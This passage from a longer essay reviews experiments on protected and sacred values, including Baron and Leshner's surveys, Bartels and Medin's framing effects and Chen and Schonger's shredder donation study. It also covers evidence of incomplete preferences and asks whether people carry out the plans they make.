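Psychologists call a value protected if the person who holds it refuses to trade it for any benefit. Baron and Spranca proposed in *Protected Values* (1997) that such values express absolute rules about actions rather than consequences. In *How Serious Are Expressions of Protected Values?* (2000), Baron and Leshner give the example of people with a protected value for forests, who say they should not buy shares in a company that destroys forests even if the purchase would make no difference. These people also tend to say that destroying a small forest is as bad as destroying a large one. Such a value resembles a constraint more than a lexical priority, which would favour saving the larger forest.

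Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues (2000), in *The Psychology of the Unthinkable*, studied sacred values, which a moral community treats as infinitely important and refuses to compare with ordinary goods. In one experiment, political activists judged routine trades, such as money for a house, and taboo trade-offs, such as money for a human organ. People responded to taboo trade-offs with moral outrage and "moral cleansing", acts that reaffirm the threatened value. The researchers' theory predicts that merely thinking about such a trade makes people feel tainted, and more so the longer they think about it. If that is right, people with sacred values have a motive not to plan in detail, because a full plan has to cover situations in which they might compromise the value.

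Baron and Leshner tested how firmly people hold protected values. They read 50 students a list of 13 acts, such as cutting down all the trees in an old-growth forest. On average, the students called 57% of the acts unacceptable however great the benefits. An interviewer then asked for benefits that might justify these acts. The students thought of some about half the time, but changed only about 10% of their answers. In a later experiment with 63 people, two groups looked for counterexamples on half of the issues. The share of protected answers fell from 48% to 34% on those issues and hardly changed on the others.

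People also seem reluctant to believe that two protected values can conflict. Another 52 people imagined being the US president and having to cut one of two programmes. When both programmes were protected, they said in 23% of cases that such choices can always be avoided, compared with 12% when neither was. Lim and Baron describe a similar idea from the political scientist Robert Jervis, that people avoid trade-offs by believing all good things go together. Someone who believes this has no reason to plan for a conflict and may have to improvise when one arises.

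### When the harm is unlikely

Baron and Leshner tested whether people still treat a value as absolute when the probability of harm is small. They asked 49 people to act as an official deciding whether to approve genetically engineered wheat. Each person judged 12 pairs of a benefit and a harm, each at 16 combinations of probabilities. One pair was halving child malnutrition in the poorest countries and making a wild plant extinct. Baron and Leshner counted the value at stake as protected if the person said the wheat was acceptable only if it caused no harm, or unacceptable even then.

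| Chance of harm | Chance of benefit | Approval when the value was not protected | Approval when it was protected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 million | 100% | 86% | 43% |
| 1 in 10 million | 10% | 49% | 13% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 100% | 72% | 28% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 100% | 51% | 10% |
| 1 in 10 | 100% | 34% | 8% |

Baron and Leshner call protected values "strong opinions, weakly held". People who had refused to accept any harm still approved the wheat in 43% of cases when the harm was extremely unlikely and the benefit certain.

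These approvals have at least two possible explanations, with different implications for plans. People may give the harm a large but finite weight, as Huemer recommends, in which case their plans can be consistent. Or they may treat tiny risks as zero, which amounts to using a risk threshold and can make plans change. To investigate this, Baron and Leshner ran another experiment with 52 people that varied both the probability of the harmful events and their number, from 1 to 125. Both affected the answers, about as much for protected values as for others. This counts against a threshold that depends on probability alone, but people could still be ignoring any risk whose expected harm is small enough.

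Someone whose preferences satisfy independence should judge the wheat by the ratio of the chance of benefit to the chance of harm. That ratio is a million to one when the benefit has a 10% chance and the harm a 1 in 10 million chance, but only 100,000 to one when the benefit is certain and the harm has a 1 in 100,000 chance. Yet when the value was protected, people approved the wheat in 13% of cases with the higher ratio and 28% of cases with the lower one. The same people judged both, so some of them must have accepted the wheat at the lower ratio and refused it at the higher one.

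Such a person could reject a plan and then accept its only step. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a trial will show the wheat works. They might reject a plan to approve it after a successful trial, because the benefit is too unlikely, and then approve it once the trial has succeeded. The dam keeper does the opposite. But people without a protected value showed the same pattern, with 49% and 72% approval, so protected values don't explain it. The pattern may even be consistent if people assumed that introducing a new wheat has drawbacks that a small chance of benefit would not outweigh.

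### When the question takes another form

Bartels and Medin, in *Are Morally-Motivated Decision Makers Insensitive to the Consequences of their Choices?*, show that people's answers depend heavily on how the question is worded. They gave 74 students three dilemmas. In one, a dam threatens 20 species of fish, and opening it for a month each year would save them but wipe out some species downstream. Half of the students stated the largest number of species they would accept losing by opening the dam. The others said whether they would open it if this wiped out 2 species, then 6, 10, 14 and 18.

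Among students who stated a number, those with more protected values accepted less harm (a correlation of −0.57), but among those who answered the series of questions, they accepted more (0.38). Bartels and Medin think that asking for a limit draws attention to whether one should act at all, while the series makes some trade-off seem appropriate and draws attention to the net benefit. Someone who cares a lot about fish may then accept more losses to save a larger number. They compare this to a person who is reluctant to sell an heirloom at any price but who, after deciding to sell, may insist on the best price possible out of respect for it.

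The way a choice is presented also affects what people approve of. Tetlock (2003) reports that people often go along with a taboo trade-off once someone describes it as a routine trade or as a tragic choice between two sacred values. In experiments by Bartels (2008), people's moral rules affected whether they approved of a harmful decision when they judged it on its own. When they judged two decisions side by side, the total harm affected their approval, but the distinction between doing harm and allowing it did not.

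This could make plans unstable even if a person's values never change. Someone making a plan compares several courses of action, which may encourage them to count the total harm. When the time comes to act, they may think only about the act in front of them and apply a rule against it. This is a conjecture, because nobody in these experiments made a plan. There is also evidence that protected values are not especially sensitive to wording. Tanner and Medin (2004), in *Protected Values: No Omission Bias and No Framing Effects*, found that framing strongly affected people with few protected values but had no effect on people with strong ones.

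### A decision that may go into the shredder

All of these studies asked about imaginary cases. Chen and Schonger (2022), in *Social preferences or sacred values?*, used real money and varied the probability that a decision would be carried out. Suppose someone has 20 francs, writes down how much of it to give to charity, and puts the decision in an envelope. With probability p, the experimenter opens the envelope and carries out the decision. Otherwise the experimenter shreds the envelope unopened, and the charity gets an amount fixed in advance.

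A person who cares only about consequences should write down the same amount whatever p is. Let d be the donation, k the fixed amount, and u(x, y) the value of keeping x and giving y. The expected value of writing d is

p × u(20 − d, d) + (1 − p) × u(20 − k, k).

Only the first term depends on d, and changing p multiplies it by the same factor for every donation, so the best donation stays the same. Chen and Schonger prove the result without assuming that the person maximises expected utility. They assume only that the person's preferences are complete and transitive and respect stochastic dominance.

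A person who gives duty lexical priority should also choose the same amount at every probability. They first look for the decisions that best satisfy their duty. Duty concerns the decision itself, so the chance that anyone carries it out is irrelevant. If several decisions satisfy duty equally well, the person chooses among them by their consequences, and the argument above applies.

Someone who trades duty against consequences may choose differently as p changes. Suppose a donor values each franc she keeps at 1, and values the act of deciding to give d francs at d − d²/40, whether or not anyone opens the envelope. Leaving out the part that doesn't depend on her choice, she maximises

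p × (20 − d) + d − d²/40,

which gives d = 20 × (1 − p). If her decision is certain to count, she gives nothing. If it has an even chance of counting, she gives 10 francs, and if it has a one in ten chance, she gives 18. As p falls, generosity costs her less on average but satisfies her sense of duty just as well.

Chen and Schonger tested this in Zurich with 264 people aged 18 to 30, most of whom had 20 francs to divide between themselves and Doctors Without Borders. The participants first saw the shredder at work. A wheel with 16 numbers then determined whose envelopes to open, with a probability of 3/16 for some people and 15/16 for others. The researchers shredded the unopened envelopes, so they could analyse only 71 decisions. People gave 25% of their money on average when their decision would probably count and 38% when it probably would not.

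In an online experiment, 902 people chose how much of a 50-cent bonus to donate to the Red Cross, knowing their decision had a 1% to 100% chance of counting. Average donations rose steadily from 18% when the decision was certain to count to 27% when it had a 1% chance. The researchers saw every decision in this version, so some people may have been trying to impress them.

| | Zurich | Online |
|---|---|---|
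| Decisions analysed | 71 | 902 |
| Average donation at the highest probability | 25% (at 15/16) | 18% (at 100%) |
| Average donation at the lowest probability | 38% (at 3/16) | 27% (at 1%) |
| Statistical significance in a simple regression | 10% level | 5% level |

To test whether donors were trying to secure a certain average income for the charity, the researchers set the fixed donation at zero for some people and at the whole sum for others. A donor with such a target should give more as p falls if the charity otherwise gets nothing, but less if it otherwise gets everything. In Zurich, people gave more as p fell in both conditions. If they were saving effort by falling back on a generous habit, we might expect them to spend less time on decisions that were unlikely to count, but they did not.

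Incommensurability doesn't explain the results well either. The theorem assumes complete preferences, so it doesn't apply to someone who can't compare five francs for herself with five for a charity, and she might give different amounts at different probabilities. But this alone doesn't explain why donations would rise as the probability falls.

Vanity is harder to rule out. Shredding hides the decision from everyone except the person who made it, and someone who likes to think of herself as generous can do so cheaply if she will probably keep the money. Chen and Schonger distinguish this motive from duty in theory, but their shredding experiment can't separate the two. The Zurich sample is also small, and both effects are modest.

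### What the donations imply for plans

If people do trade duty against consequences, they may decide one thing in advance and another once their decision is certain to count. Take the donor who gives 18 francs when her decision has a one in ten chance of counting. If the wheel picks her envelope and the experimenter lets her reconsider, her decision is certain to count, so by the same values she gives nothing. Her plan is therefore dynamically inconsistent.

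Unlike the dam keeper, the donor is dutiful when duty requires little sacrifice and becomes less so when she has to make a larger one. Chen and Schonger cite two similar findings from outside the laboratory. In one, people were less likely to join the bone marrow registry if members of their ethnic group were more likely to be called on to donate. In the other, prospective parents were more likely to choose to end a pregnancy affected by Down syndrome after a diagnosis than when asked hypothetically. But people in these studies could change their decisions, and the researchers did not assign the probabilities at random, so other differences may explain the results.

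The donor need not violate independence, because when the experimenter shreds her envelope, "I decided to give 18 francs" and "I decided to give nothing" are different outcomes for her, even though the charity gets the same amount. Whether she reverses her decision depends on what she thinks duty requires. If each new decision has a moral value of its own, she will reconsider and keep the money. If she thinks she has a duty not to go back on a generous decision, she may let it stand. Chen and Schonger made every decision irrevocable and showed each person only one probability, so we can't tell from the experiments whether people would reverse their decisions.

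Surveys of protected values call for caution. A survey answer has almost no chance of being carried out, so people who trade duty against consequences will tend to sound more dutiful than they would be in a real choice. Baron and Leshner acknowledge that their results do not predict behaviour, and add that people who violate a value may still hold it sincerely and feel guilty afterwards.

### Evidence of incomplete preferences

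Experiments cannot easily show that someone's preferences are incomplete, as Kay's are, because a person who has to choose will choose something. One sign of incompleteness is that different methods of measuring preferences give different answers. *Reasons and Means to Model Preferences as Incomplete* reports an experiment by Amos Tversky and colleagues in which 104 people saw two options side by side, and 48% chose a particular one. Another 170 people did a matching task, which asks what change would make two options equally good, and only 12% of their answers favoured that same option. If people had a clear ranking of the two options, the method should not have mattered so much.

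*Eliciting and Distinguishing Between Weak and Incomplete Preferences* (2021) takes another approach, letting participants pick one or more items from each of many menus. Participants also receive some money. At the end, the experimenter draws one menu at random and asks them to choose a single item from it. They keep all their money if they picked that item earlier, and lose some of it otherwise. This gives them a reason to pick all of their favourite items and nothing else. It also penalises them for changing their minds, so the design is better suited to measuring preferences than to measuring how often people abandon their earlier choices.

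*Ever since Ellsberg* (Dembo, Kariv and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed recent evidence. It reanalyses an experiment in which 154 people each made 50 investment decisions. In each decision, they divided a budget among three assets, whose prices changed every time. Each asset paid out in a different state of the world. One state had a known probability of one third, and the other two shared the remaining two thirds in unknown proportions.

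Dembo and colleagues looked for two kinds of inconsistency. A pairwise reversal occurs when someone chooses portfolio X although they could have afforded Y with money left over, and on another occasion chooses Y although they could have afforded X. A longer cycle involves three or more portfolios and is like Alex's circle of computers. They interpret pairwise reversals as failures of completeness, because someone maximising a complete preference would not make them. Cycles that contain no pairwise reversal are failures of transitivity.

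Only 20 of the 154 people (13%) were perfectly consistent. The other 134 made at least one pairwise reversal, and 25 people (16%) also had cycles without any pairwise reversals. So incompleteness and intransitivity appear together, but incompleteness is much more common. The inconsistencies were mostly small. For the median person, reducing every budget by 3.6% would have been enough to remove them all. A similar experiment with 168 people, in which all the probabilities were known, gave nearly the same results.

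Pairwise reversals fit the small-improvement test. If Y leaves money over, the person chose X even though they could have had a slightly better version of Y. But people also reverse their choices when they are careless or their tastes change, and counting reversals doesn't distinguish these causes. The investments also involved only money, which people can compare more easily than friendship and duty. The study therefore shows that small inconsistencies are normal, but not that they come from values that resist comparison.

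### What a direct test would require

None of these studies asked people with protected values to make a plan and then observed whether they carried it out. Research on financial risk shows how someone could do this. *Dynamic Inconsistency in Risky Choice* (Heimer, Iliewa and colleagues, 2021) used records from an online broker with about 190,000 traders in over 150 countries. The broker required traders to state, when they bought an asset, how large a gain or loss would make them sell. Most set a smaller limit for losses than for gains. But after losing money they tended to move the loss limit and keep the asset, and after gaining money they tended to sell early.

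The same pattern appeared in two experiments with 940 people, who could accept or refuse a series of fair bets and stop at any time. More than 80% of plans involved stopping sooner after losses than after gains, and only 7% involved the reverse. The average person who started betting set a gain limit 3.81 times as large as the loss limit. But in practice, people were more likely to stop after winning than after losing.

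Some participants had binding plans, others had plans they could change, and a third group made no plan. People with binding plans were more willing to start betting than people with no plan, which suggests that some of them foresaw that they might not otherwise bet as they intended. But people who could change their plans were just as willing to start, and most of them then departed from their plans. In the terms of dynamic choice theory, the participants were only partly sophisticated.

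These participants had no absolute value at stake, so a test of protected values would need a comparison group. Researchers could ask people which acts they would never perform for any benefit, then give them a real decision involving one of those acts, such as a donation that helps one cause and harms another. Each person would write down what they would do if a certain situation arose, and those who reached that situation would choose again. People without the protected value would do the same. If both groups abandoned their plans equally often, the value would not be the cause. To rule out changes of taste, the researchers would also have to ask participants to rank the final outcomes both when they planned and when they chose again. They would have to give some participants a binding plan to find out whether they anticipated the change.

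Incommensurable options would be easier to test because the experiment needs no uncertainty. Researchers could give participants Kay's two-step choice with real goods and count how many wait and then take the worse version of what they turned down.

A test of risk thresholds would need many more people. With a 2% chance of reaching the second decision, as in the dam keeper's case, only about 200 of every 10,000 participants would face it. Raising the chance to 20% would bring the number to 2,000 but make a change of plan harder to detect, because with a 1% threshold, only risks between 1% and 5% would cause one, instead of risks between 1% and 50%.
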